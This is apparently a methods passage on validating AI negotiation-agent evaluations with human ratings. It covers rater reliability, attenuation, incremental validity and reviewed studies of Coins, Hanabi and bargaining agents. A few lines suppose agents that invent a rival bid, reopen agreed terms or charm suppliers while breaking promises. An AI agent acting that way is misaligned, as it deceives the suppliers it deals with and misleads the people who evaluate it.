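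Percentages of agreement can be misleading. Annotators for *MEDAL* (2025) agreed over 89% of the time on whether chatbot conversations had particular faults. But if 5% of messages contain a false statement and two raters each mark 5% of messages at random, they will agree on 90.5% of messages on average without reading any.

Small samples also make agreement hard to measure. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), two people rated each of twelve medical training dialogues. The ICC was .13 for naturalness and slightly negative for fluency and coherence. A negative ICC means two ratings of the same dialogue were less alike than ratings of different dialogues. With only twelve pairs of ratings, an ICC of zero has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −.54 to .54, so the raters may have agreed fairly well or not at all.

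### How many raters?

The *Spearman–Brown formula* predicts how much averaging will help. If one rating has reliability $\rho_1$, the average of *k* ratings has reliability

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

Unreliable ratings also make the game look less valid than it is. If the game score and the quality that people are rating have a true correlation $r_{true}$, the study can expect to observe

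$$r_{obs} = r_{true}\sqrt{\rho_x \rho_k}$$

where $\rho_x$ is the reliability of the game score. This weakening is called *attenuation*. With a true correlation of .50, a game reliability of .80 and a single-rater reliability of .30, the results are:

| Raters per agent | Reliability of the average rating | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | .24 |
| 5 | .68 | .37 |
| 10 | .81 | .40 |
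| 20 | .90 | .42 |

The first few raters help most. Even with an unlimited number, the correlation would reach only .45, because the game score also contains errors. With ten raters per agent, having each agent play the game twice and averaging its scores would help as much as adding ten more raters.

The group can use a pilot study to choose the number of raters. *PainterBench* (2026), which tests how creatively language models draw, set a target reliability of .75. Reaching that target takes $3(1-\rho_1)/\rho_1$ raters, rounded up, where $\rho_1$ is the reliability of a single rater. This gives three raters if $\rho_1$ is .50, seven if it is .30 and fourteen if it is .18. *PainterBench* used the lower bound of its pilot estimate, a sensible precaution when the pilot is small, and settled on twelve raters.

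### More raters don't replace more agents

The number of agents limits what the study can show, however reliable the ratings are. An observed correlation of .50 has a 95% confidence interval of about −.10 to .83 with 12 agents, .07 to .77 with 20, and .26 to .68 with 50. Adding raters makes each agent's score more accurate, but 20 agents are still a small sample of those the group might have tested.

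Suppose the group can afford 200 ratings in total. Under the same assumptions as before, it could divide them in these ways:

| Agents | Raters per agent | Expected correlation | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | .42 | 22% |
| 20 | 10 | .40 | 42% |
| 50 | 4 | .36 | 72% |
| 200 | 1 | .24 | 94% |

Using many agents with one rater each is the best way to detect a relationship, even though the correlation looks weakest. The group would still need a second rater for some agents to estimate single-rater reliability. Each extra agent also needs a game score and a real negotiation, which may cost far more than a rating.

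The agents also have to differ. Suppose fifty agents are built on five models, and the choice of model accounts for half of the variance in both game scores and ratings. The fifty agents then provide about as much information on the correlation between scores and ratings as fifteen unrelated agents would, by the usual approximation for clustered data. Changing a line in a prompt is an easy way to create more agents, but it may not add much evidence.

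Researchers who compare AI systems face a similar choice between rating more items and collecting more ratings of each item, and their results conflict. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating many documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulated comparisons of two models that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible for the same total number of ratings. The best split depends on what the researchers measure and how much people disagree about each item.

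The number of raters needed also depends on whether the analysis tracks who gave each rating. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) tracked this, and the best number of raters for one measure rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset. A strict rater is strict about every item, so a hundred ratings from five people give less information than a hundred from fifty. For the purchasing group, the items are transcripts, and more transcripts of the same twenty agents can't replace more agents.

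### Is disagreement error?

All these calculations count disagreement between raters as error, and personnel psychologists have argued about whether it should be counted that way. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996), estimated the interrater reliability of supervisors' ratings of overall performance at .52. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) raised the estimate to .65, with .57 for managers and .68 for other employees. It recommends using figures for the particular job instead of one overall average.

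Psychologists often use these figures to correct for attenuation, by dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. An observed correlation of .25 becomes .35 if the reliability is .52, and .31 if it is .65. The correction makes sense only if the remaining variation in the ratings is error.

Murphy and DeShon disputed this in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* (2000), arguing that differences between raters are partly systematic rather than random measurement error. For example, one supervisor may know an employee's work with clients while another knows how he manages deliveries. If he is better with clients, the supervisors can rate him differently and both be right.

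Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, replied that Murphy and DeShon had confused reliability, which concerns how far ratings depend on who gives them, with validity, which concerns whether they measure performance. They thought their critics' position would leave psychology without a usable measurement model. Murphy and DeShon answered in *Progress in psychometrics* (2000) that a measurement model should reflect how people actually arrive at their ratings.

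Correcting for attenuation estimates how well the game would predict the average rating of a very large number of similar raters. But that average may not be the right standard, because the suppliers doing the rating can share a bias. If they all like charming agents, the correction will make a game that rewards charm look even better.

It is also uncertain how much of the variation in ratings comes from the raters. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed ratings of more than 4,000 managers by their bosses, peers, subordinates and themselves. Raters' personal tendencies accounted for 62% of the variance in one dataset and 53% in the other, while the managers' performance accounted for 21% and 25%. The raters' roles had little effect. Jackson and colleagues warn that the statistical method behind these figures can be misleading,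 and they found large differences between roles in their own study.

Their results depended heavily on how they classified differences between roles. In one sample, the combined ratings had a reliability of .34 or less if these differences counted as error, but at least .81 if they counted as real information about performance. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* also argues that different roles offer alternative and perhaps equally valid views. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people in different roles see different behaviour and interpret it from their own position.

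If a supplier rates purchasing agent 12 a 5 and an observer who knows about the agent's invented bid rates it a 2, averaging them to 3.5 hides the most useful information, which is the difference between the two ratings. The group should report the ratings from each role separately.

Disagreement within a role is more often error, but perhaps not all of it is. In a later study of supervisors' ratings, *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues found that half of the variance in one sample's overall scores came from the managers' general performance and the other half from raters. They also considered the possibility that about a third of the systematic rater variance reflected real differences in what supervisors saw, which would raise the reliability of those scores from .50 to about .66. They took that fraction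 from assessment centres, where it describes how much candidates' ratings vary between exercises, so it is only a rough guess about supervisors.

### Different norms of fair bargaining

Suppliers may also disagree because they have different ideas of fairness. Suppose agents 13 and 14 both end up paying $9.90 a unit. Agent 13 opens at $8.50 and comes up in steps. Agent 14 offers $9.90 at the start and doesn't move. Suppliers who are used to haggling may see agent 14 as rigid, while those who are used to list prices may find agent 13's opening offer insulting:

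| | Suppliers used to haggling | Suppliers used to list prices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 13 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Agent 14 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

The agents' average ratings are equal, although both groups see a clear difference between the agents. Scores in a game that rewards step-by-step concessions could correlate positively with the first group's ratings, negatively with the second's and not at all with the average. The manufacturer would then do better to choose an agent for each kind of supplier than to look for the best agent overall.

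A similar problem can arise when researchers combine people's choices. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to choose the better of two negotiation dialogues. They used these choices to estimate one set of weights for how much the buyer saved, how far it moved the price and whether it got the product it wanted. The resulting score predicted the choices better than profit alone (.80 compared with .68, where .50 is guessing). But a single set of weights can't show whether everyone cared about all three things or some people cared only about price and others only about the product.

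To test whether groups hold different norms, the purchasing group could compare agreement within each group with agreement between groups. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) does this for people who judged the safety of AI-generated images. Its *Group Association Index* divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. The index was 1.38 for Black Generation Z raters but only 1.03 for Generation Z raters as a whole, a difference that grouping raters by age alone would have hidden. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) uses the same index and finds low agreement between demographic groups.

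Researchers who try enough groupings will find a high index by chance. The purchasing group should choose how to divide the raters before seeing the ratings, then shuffle the group labels many times to see how often an equally high index appears. Splitting ten suppliers into two groups of five also makes each average less reliable. If a single rater's reliability is .18, the average's reliability falls from .69 to .52, although the loss will be smaller if the members of each group agree with each other more closely than all ten do.

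### Telling standards from noise

Repeated ratings can show whether a difference between observers is stable. The group could give observers the same transcripts again after a month, in a different order. Given the variance shares in the first table, one observer's two sets of ratings would correlate .69 if taste stays the same and errors don't. Two different observers' ratings would correlate only .38, because their tastes differ. If there were no gap between these correlations, observers would disagree with their own earlier ratings as much as with each other's, and most of their disagreement would be noise.

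The group needs figures for both each rater's self-consistency and the agreement between raters. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt found that people always agreed with themselves more than with others, so self-consistency alone doesn't show how many raters are needed. McKee and colleagues' coin-game figures cover only self-consistency.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) gives a clear example of a stable difference between raters. Three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and the strictest and most lenient differed by 1.25 standard deviations on average. The strictest, Rater C, considered the responses more harmful and less helpful than the others did, and put more emphasis on cultural context and the therapeutic relationship. Because Rater C was applying a different standard, adding a fourth expert wouldn't remove the difference.

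If raters differ only in severity, the group can adjust for it. A *many-facet Rasch model* estimates severity along with the quality of whatever people are rating:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_a - \delta_i - s_r - \tau_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability of giving score *k*, $\theta_a$ is how cooperative agent *a* is, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score well on item *i*, $s_r$ is how strict rater *r* is, and $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to move from score *k* − 1 to *k*. Suppose an average observer is equally likely to give agent 7 a 3 or a 4. Under the model, an observer one unit stricter will choose the 4 only 27% of the time when deciding between the two. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used such models to show that language models differed systematically from people in how severely they rated hate speech.

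The model needs raters whose assignments overlap. If a rater has scored only agent 3, the model can't determine whether she is strict or agent 3 was difficult. It also can't recover distinctions that a rater never made. When rating whether the AI kept appropriate boundaries, Rater C gave 332 of 360 responses the same score. Adding a point to each of those ratings would correct the average but reveal almost nothing about which responses were better.

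An observer can apply a standard consistently and still rate agents unfairly. Always marking agents down for very low opening offers applies a norm of bargaining, but always marking them down for American spelling doesn't judge their conduct. The group should therefore ask observers who disagree to point to the messages that lowered their ratings and explain why. It can then correct misreadings, exclude reasons unrelated to how the agent bargained, and report the remaining differences by group.

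## When do ratings add information to objective results?

Recruiting observers, hiding the endings from them and collecting their reasons all cost money. The group should pay for this only if the ratings add information that is missing from prices, signatures and delivery records.

One way to find out is to test whether the ratings improve a forecast. Suppose the manufacturer will invite new bids next year and wants to know which agents' suppliers will bid again. The group already knows how well each agent's contracts paid the suppliers. It can use that to forecast the share of each agent's suppliers who will return, then add the suppliers' ratings and see whether the forecast improves. The improvement is the ratings' *incremental validity*, the amount a measure improves prediction when another measure is already in use.

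### Calculating the gain

Let *a* be the correlation between the result and the later event, *b* the correlation between the rating and the event, and *c* the correlation between the result and the rating. The result alone explains $a^2$ of the variation in the event. Together, the two measures explain

$$R^2 = \frac{a^2 + b^2 - 2abc}{1 - c^2}$$

and the gain from adding the rating is

$$R^2 - a^2 = \frac{(b - ac)^2}{1 - c^2}$$

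The product *ac* is the correlation that the rating would have with the event if it only echoed the result. The rating adds information to the extent that *b* differs from this figure:

| | Rating brings something new | Rating mostly repeats the result |
|---|---|---|
| Result and event (*a*) | .30 | .30 |
| Rating and event (*b*) | .40 | .30 |
| Result and rating (*c*) | .50 | .80 |
| Correlation expected from an echo (*ac*) | .15 | .24 |
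| Explained by the result alone | 9% | 9% |
| Explained by both | 17% | 10% |

In the right-hand column, the rating predicts the event as well as the result does, but it adds only one percentage point.

Ratings and objective results often differ. In 1995, Bommer and colleagues combined earlier studies of job performance and found a corrected correlation of only about .39 between objective measures and ratings. So one can't replace the other, but this doesn't show that ratings add information. If the result correlates .30 with the event being predicted, a rating that correlates .39 with the result and .12 with the event adds nothing to the prediction.

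A rating can improve a forecast even if it doesn't predict the event on its own. With *a* = .30, *b* = 0 and *c* = .50, the two measures together explain 12% of the variation, compared with 9% for the objective result alone. Psychologists call this *suppression*. It could happen if suppliers' ratings reflected only the part of their price that came from a cardboard shortage, and the shortage had no effect on whether they returned. The statistical model would then subtract some of the rating to remove this luck from the price. A high rating would lower the forecast, so the group should check the sign of the rating's weight as well as the size of the gain.

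Better prediction from adding ratings also doesn't prove that ratings measure something different from results. Suppose both are noisy measures of one quality, they correlate .50 with each other, and the quality correlates .50 with the event being predicted. Each measure alone explains 12.5% of the variation in the event, and the two together explain 16.7%. Recording the result of a second contract for each agent would produce the same improvement, because it also averages out noise.

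Twenty agents are too few for a convincing test. If the result explains 9% of the variation, adding random numbers as a second predictor would raise that figure by about five points on average, so an observed gain of eight points would mean little. The group would need about 80 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain like the one in the left-hand column, and more than 700 for the one in the right-hand column. It should also test the forecast on agents left out of the fit, for example by fitting the model to nineteen agents, forecasting the twentieth and repeating this for each agent.

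### Ratings and scores in the Coins game

The coin-collecting experiments by McKee and colleagues compare ratings with objective results in unusual detail. They date from 2022, so their findings are mainly of historical interest, but their design is still useful.

Two players of different colours move around a small room where coins of both colours appear. In the first study, a player gained one point for taking any coin. If the coin was the other player's colour, the other player lost two points. Each player therefore gained by taking every coin in reach, but the two did best together if each collected only their own colour. In the second and third studies, the researchers raised every payoff by two points so that nobody could lose points.

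The researchers trained each agent to maximise

$$U = r_{own}\cos\theta + r_{other}\sin\theta$$

where $r_{own}$ and $r_{other}$ are the points that the agent and the other player receive. With θ = 0°, the agent cares only about its own points. With θ = 45°, it gives both players' points an equal weight of about .71. Under the original payoffs, taking a coin of the other player's colour is worth 1 to the selfish agent but .71 − 1.41 = −.71 to the prosocial one, which therefore learned to leave such coins alone. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing about half of its moves with random ones, which gave them four agents in all.

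In Studies 1 and 2, people played twelve one-minute rounds, three with each agent. After every round, they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent was. After every second round, they said which of the last two agents they preferred. In Study 3, people rated a single agent and then chose whether to play with it again.

The researchers tried to predict these preferences in three ways, from which agents people had met, from the points people had scored, and from their ratings of warmth and competence. The table gives the share of variation that each model explained:

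| | Which agents | Player's score | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (101 people, stated preference) | .362 | .363 | .436 |
| Study 2 (99 people, stated preference) | .403 | .214 | .496 |
| Study 3 (301 people, choice to play again) | .188 | .101 | .242 |

The ratings did best in every study. Their lead over the score was .07 in Study 1 and .28 in Study 2, where a selfish agent could no longer make people lose points. People may have paid more attention to their points when they could lose them.

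The columns come from separate models, so the difference between two of them isn't the incremental validity of the ratings, but for Study 3 it does give a minimum. A model with both the score and the ratings must fit at least as well as one with the ratings alone, so adding the ratings to the score improved the figure by at least .14. The score still mattered in the combined model, where one standard deviation more points multiplied the odds of a second round by 1.47 and one standard deviation more perceived warmth multiplied them by 2.27. For someone otherwise undecided, that would raise the chance of playing again from 50% to 60% for the increase in points and to 69% for the increase in warmth.

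Competence counted against an agent in the first two studies. If two agents seemed equally warm, each extra point of competence multiplied the odds of preferring the more competent one by 0.78 in Study 1 and 0.81 in Study 2. This makes sense if the agent is selfish, because a skilful rival takes more of your coins. People did prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the efficient one. In Study 3, competence had no clear effect on whether people played again, either on its own or alongside the score. (The paper's main text says that competence remained significant alongside the score, but the appendix gives p = .44.)

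The purchasing group should therefore be careful about combining competence and warmth items into one total. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale emphasises ability, and suppliers might not want to deal again with an agent that is very good at getting its way.

The score was also at a disadvantage in these experiments because the screen showed people the last three coins collected but never a running total, so they may have had only a rough idea of how many points they had won. In a contract negotiation, suppliers know their price to the cent, so ratings may have less of an advantage over results.

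### When the rater also makes the choice

In all three studies, the same person supplied both the rating and the preference. Someone who had just rated an agent as cold might say they preferred the other one to be consistent. A bad mood might also lead a person to give an agent a low rating and then refuse to play with it, even though the agent's behavior caused neither.

Study 3 deals with part of this problem. People rated their agent before they knew there would be a choice, so they couldn't have adjusted the rating to justify their choice. The choice also had real consequences, because it determined how they spent the next round and they earned money for their points. But they could still have made their choice fit the rating they had just given. A passing mood could also easily have affected both, since the whole study took about six minutes.

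Some of the ratings' advantage in Study 3 must come from differences between people who met the same agent, which is another reason for caution. Knowing which of the four agents a person had met explained .188 of the variation in choices, while the ratings explained .242 (first column of the table). A validation study averages the ratings for each agent, which removes these differences between people. With only four agents, the experiment can't show whether average ratings predict an agent's popularity better than average scores do.

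When the same person provides both the rating and the outcome, her mood could inflate the correlation between them. Suppose a supplier's rating of an agent and her willingness to return are each the sum of the agent's conduct, her mood and random error, all unrelated and with equal variance. The conduct and mood are the same in both sums, but the errors differ. Her rating will then correlate .67 with her own willingness to return but only .33 with that of another supplier whom the agent treated equally well and whose mood is unrelated to hers.

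The group can avoid this by randomly splitting each agent's suppliers in half and using the ratings from one half to forecast how many suppliers in the other half bid again. This wastes some data, but a supplier's mood can no longer create the correlation. The group could also use the ratings to forecast events that the raters don't decide, such as whether the agent makes a false statement in its next negotiation.

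### Forecasting ratings in Hanabi

McKee and colleagues used ratings to predict people's choices, but in the purchasing group's main study, the game score has to predict the ratings. The closest existing example comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which partners rely on each other's hints.

McKee and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Siu and colleagues, which compared learned and rule-based partners, as evidence that people can strongly prefer one of two agents that bring them similar results. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) likewise reports that people considered rule-based agents better teammates even though learned agents had begun to perform slightly better. In the later *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, people also rated a rule-based Hanabi agent above a learned one, although the learned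 agent had trained by playing with the rule-based one.

These studies showed that the score missed something people cared about. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) examined whether researchers could predict which agents people prefer without using human participants. The researchers collected publicly available Hanabi agents, had every pair play together and calculated a range of measures from the games. They then had 241 people play with some of the agents and compared the measures with the participants' preferences.

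The score that a person and an agent reached together, the most obvious result of a game, predicted people's ratings of the agent less well than some measures from games between agents, including how varied the agent's actions were and how well it worked with other AI systems. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to test agents cheaply before people play with them.

The evidence is weaker than it may seem from the 241 participants, because there were only eight agents. With eight agents, an observed correlation of .70 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.01 to .94. The significance tests had many more data points because they treated individual ratings as the observations, but all those ratings describe the same eight agents, so they are weak evidence that the pattern would hold for a ninth.

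One of the eight agents chose its moves at random, and a single agent like that can produce a high correlation. If a measure and people's preferences are unrelated across the other seven agents, but the random agent falls four standard deviations below the others' average on both, the correlation across all eight will be about .7. The purchasing group should calculate its correlations with and without its worst agent, and it shouldn't include a very weak agent just to increase the spread of the scores.

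Hanabi partners also share a goal, so a measure that predicts which agent people enjoy helping may not predict which one they will trust with an order worth half a million dollars.

### Equal results from different bargaining

The argument for ratings is strongest when agents reach the same result in very different ways. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In the study, 216 people played a chip-trading game much like the one in *Choose Your Agent*, also in groups of three. Everyone started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to every player, and each player's private value for any other colour was between 10 cents and a dollar.

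The researchers then gave groups of AI agents the same starting chips and values. In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and agents built on GPT-4o achieved 62%, so people and agents look similar on this measure.

People tended to ask for about as many chips as they gave. The GPT-4o agents often gave more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and other agents accepted most of their offers. But by giving away chips early, the GPT-4o agents often left themselves unable to accept a better trade later. In one example, a player gains $1.80 by trading away nine red chips, then can't take a $2.00 offer on the next turn because it requires ten red chips.

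A third kind of player was a program that estimated the other players' values and made the most profitable offer it could. It achieved 74% to 80% of the possible gain, but it asked for more than it gave, and the other players often refused. Someone looking only at results would choose this program, even though such frequent refusals could do harm in a long relationship with suppliers.

Qian and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer ones may bargain differently. Each group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment can't show how the generous agents would do against people. The researchers warn that their generosity could lead the agents to give too much away to tougher opponents.

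The experiment shows that results can miss differences in how agents bargain, but it doesn't show that ratings would detect them. Qian and colleagues found the differences by counting chips and calculating what each offer was worth. The purchasing group can similarly count concessions and reopened terms in its transcripts, so it should ask what ratings add to both the results and these counts. If suppliers' ratings improve the forecast when it uses only the price, but not when it also includes a count of reopened terms, the group could use the count, which is cheaper and easier to check than ratings.

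### An agent that won with favours

*The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a negotiator can win and stay popular. It used a competition held in 2018, before agents could write fluent text of their own. Teams submitted programs that negotiated with people through offers, emoji and short messages. Each of the 240 participants negotiated with the same agent three times, for seven minutes each time.

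Likeability was the total score on three questions about how satisfied people were with the agreement, how much they liked the agent, and whether they would negotiate with it again. On average, people liked agents less when the agents finished further ahead of them, and more when the two sides created more value together. If these results came from simple regressions, the correlations were only about −.17 and .25, so exceptions could have been common.

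The trade-off appeared only when the two sides found a lot of value, when people liked agents less for taking most of it. When they found little, winning either went with more liking or had no relation to it (the paper is inconsistent about which). Mell and colleagues suggest that people who missed a better deal may not have realised they were losing, or may have minded an unequal split less.

The winner, an agent called Equalist, offered people a very good deal in the first negotiation in return for a very good deal for itself in the second. It then bargained hard in the third. Its average rose from 24.5 points in the first negotiation to 36.1 in the second, and it finished with 89.7 in total, compared with an average of 77.0 for all the agents. Mell and colleagues report that this didn't seem to make it less likeable. They think people understood they owed a favour but had trouble keeping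 track of how large it was.

Early ratings can be misleading. Someone who rated Equalist after the first negotiation might well have called it generous and then been poorly prepared for the third. A supplier whose first contract with agent 13 is unusually favourable could make the same mistake. If the group wants to forecast long relationships, it should collect ratings after more than one contract.

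The likeability scale also overlaps with the result, because one of its three questions asks about satisfaction with the agreement. This probably raises *c*, the correlation between ratings and results, and reduces the information the rating adds. A group that already has the price should analyse that question separately.

The organisers gave no prize for likeability. They reasoned that being liked in the first negotiation should help an agent earn points in the next two, so its total score would already include the useful part of likeability. This makes sense if the group can wait for the later results. Ratings are more useful when the group has to choose an agent now and needs a forecast of those results.

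### What negotiators' feelings forecast

Research on human negotiators gives the best evidence that feelings about one negotiation predict later events. Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009), in *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, surveyed people who had negotiated job offers and followed up a year later. Those who had felt better about the negotiation (higher "subjective value") were more satisfied with their pay and job and less inclined to leave. The economic value of the offer had no apparent effect on these outcomes.

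This result is striking because one might expect a higher salary to make people happier with their salary. But the same people reported both their feelings and the later answers, so a generally cheerful person could have scored well both times. People who intend to leave also may not resign. The surveys were a year apart, which at least rules out a passing mood as the explanation.

In a two-round experiment that Curhan and colleagues published in 2010, negotiators who reported higher subjective value after the first round earned more in the second, both individually and jointly with their counterparts. This held after the researchers controlled for the economic results of the first round, so subjective value added predictive information beyond those results. It also predicted whether negotiators wanted to deal with the same counterpart again, which the objective results did not.

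Skill could explain part of this. Good negotiators may feel pleased with themselves after the first round and do well in the second regardless of how they feel. Controlling for the first round's points only partly accounts for skill, because one result is a noisy measure of it.

Who gets the gain also matters. Suppose a supplier who enjoyed her first negotiation with agent 8 earns five points more in the second, and the two sides together earn three points more. Agent 8, as the manufacturer, then earns two points less. Her enjoyment predicts a better result for her and for the pair, but a worse one for agent 8.

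Vaccaro and Curhan describe research showing that subjective value can also trigger hubristic pride, which undermines a negotiator's later performance. The two findings may be compatible if different feelings have different effects. The Subjective Value Inventory covers both pride and trust, and trust could plausibly help the next negotiation while pride makes the negotiator careless. The group should therefore test each part of the questionnaire separately before combining them.

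Results can influence later bargaining through feelings. Mislin, Boumgarden and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange*, found that a profitable or unprofitable exchange changed people's feelings, their concern for the other side and their opening positions in a later negotiation. They argue that these feelings motivate people to settle scores.

If a bad price makes a supplier's next opening offer more aggressive only because it annoys her, a rating that measures her annoyance well can replace the price in forecasting that offer. Suppose the price correlates .50 with the rating, the rating correlates .40 with the offer, and the price has no other influence on the offer. The price then correlates .50 × .40 = .20 with the offer and explains 4% of its variation. The rating explains 16%, and adding the price does not improve the forecast.

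The overlap between ratings and results also depends on how the agents differ. *Parallel and Divergent Predictors of Objective and Subjective Value in Negotiation* distinguishes factors that improve both from those that improve one at the other's expense. If the twenty agents differ mainly in how well they find terms that suit both sides, the better agents will save the manufacturer more money and please suppliers more. But the agents that save more will probably please suppliers less if the main difference is toughness.

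Ratings can be especially valuable in the second case. Suppose the group wants to forecast the manufacturer's profit from next year's contracts, which correlates .30 with this year's savings and .40 with suppliers' ratings. Savings and ratings together explain 17% of the variation in profit if they correlate .50 with each other, but 35% if they correlate −.30, because each measure then compensates for what the other leaves out.

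### Where ratings help and where they mislead

The value of a supplier's rating depends on which later event the group wants to forecast:

| Later event | Already on file | What her rating is likely to add |
|---|---|---|
| She bids for next year's contract | The price she received | Quite a lot, because the decision is hers and the talks may affect it |
| The agent reopens agreed terms with another supplier | A count of the terms it reopened with her | Little, unless she knows the reasons for the changes |
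| The agent gets a low price from another supplier | The price it got from her | Little, if she judged it mainly by that price |
| An audit finds that the agent invented a rival bid | The price and the transcript | Nothing if she believed the bid, and possibly a misleading impression of honesty |

The same reasoning applies to principals' ratings. In Project Deal, the average fairness ratings were nearly equal, so they would not have helped anyone predict which model would get the better price next time.

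Ratings that add information about current agents can make forecasts worse when the agents change. Suppose the group fits its forecast to agents like those in the left-hand column of the first table, giving the rating a weight of .33 and the result a weight of .13. The developers then release new agents that are better at charming suppliers but more careless about promises, so ratings now correlate −.20 with whether suppliers return. If the other correlations stay the same, the old forecast will correlate −.06 with whether suppliers return. The group would forecast better using only the result, which still correlates .30.

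Training on human approval makes this more likely. McKee and colleagues suggest that people's preferences could be a useful training goal, but they also cite Goodhart's warning that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Whenever a developer changes the model behind an agent, the group should follow some of its new contracts for another six months and check that the ratings still predict the outcomes.
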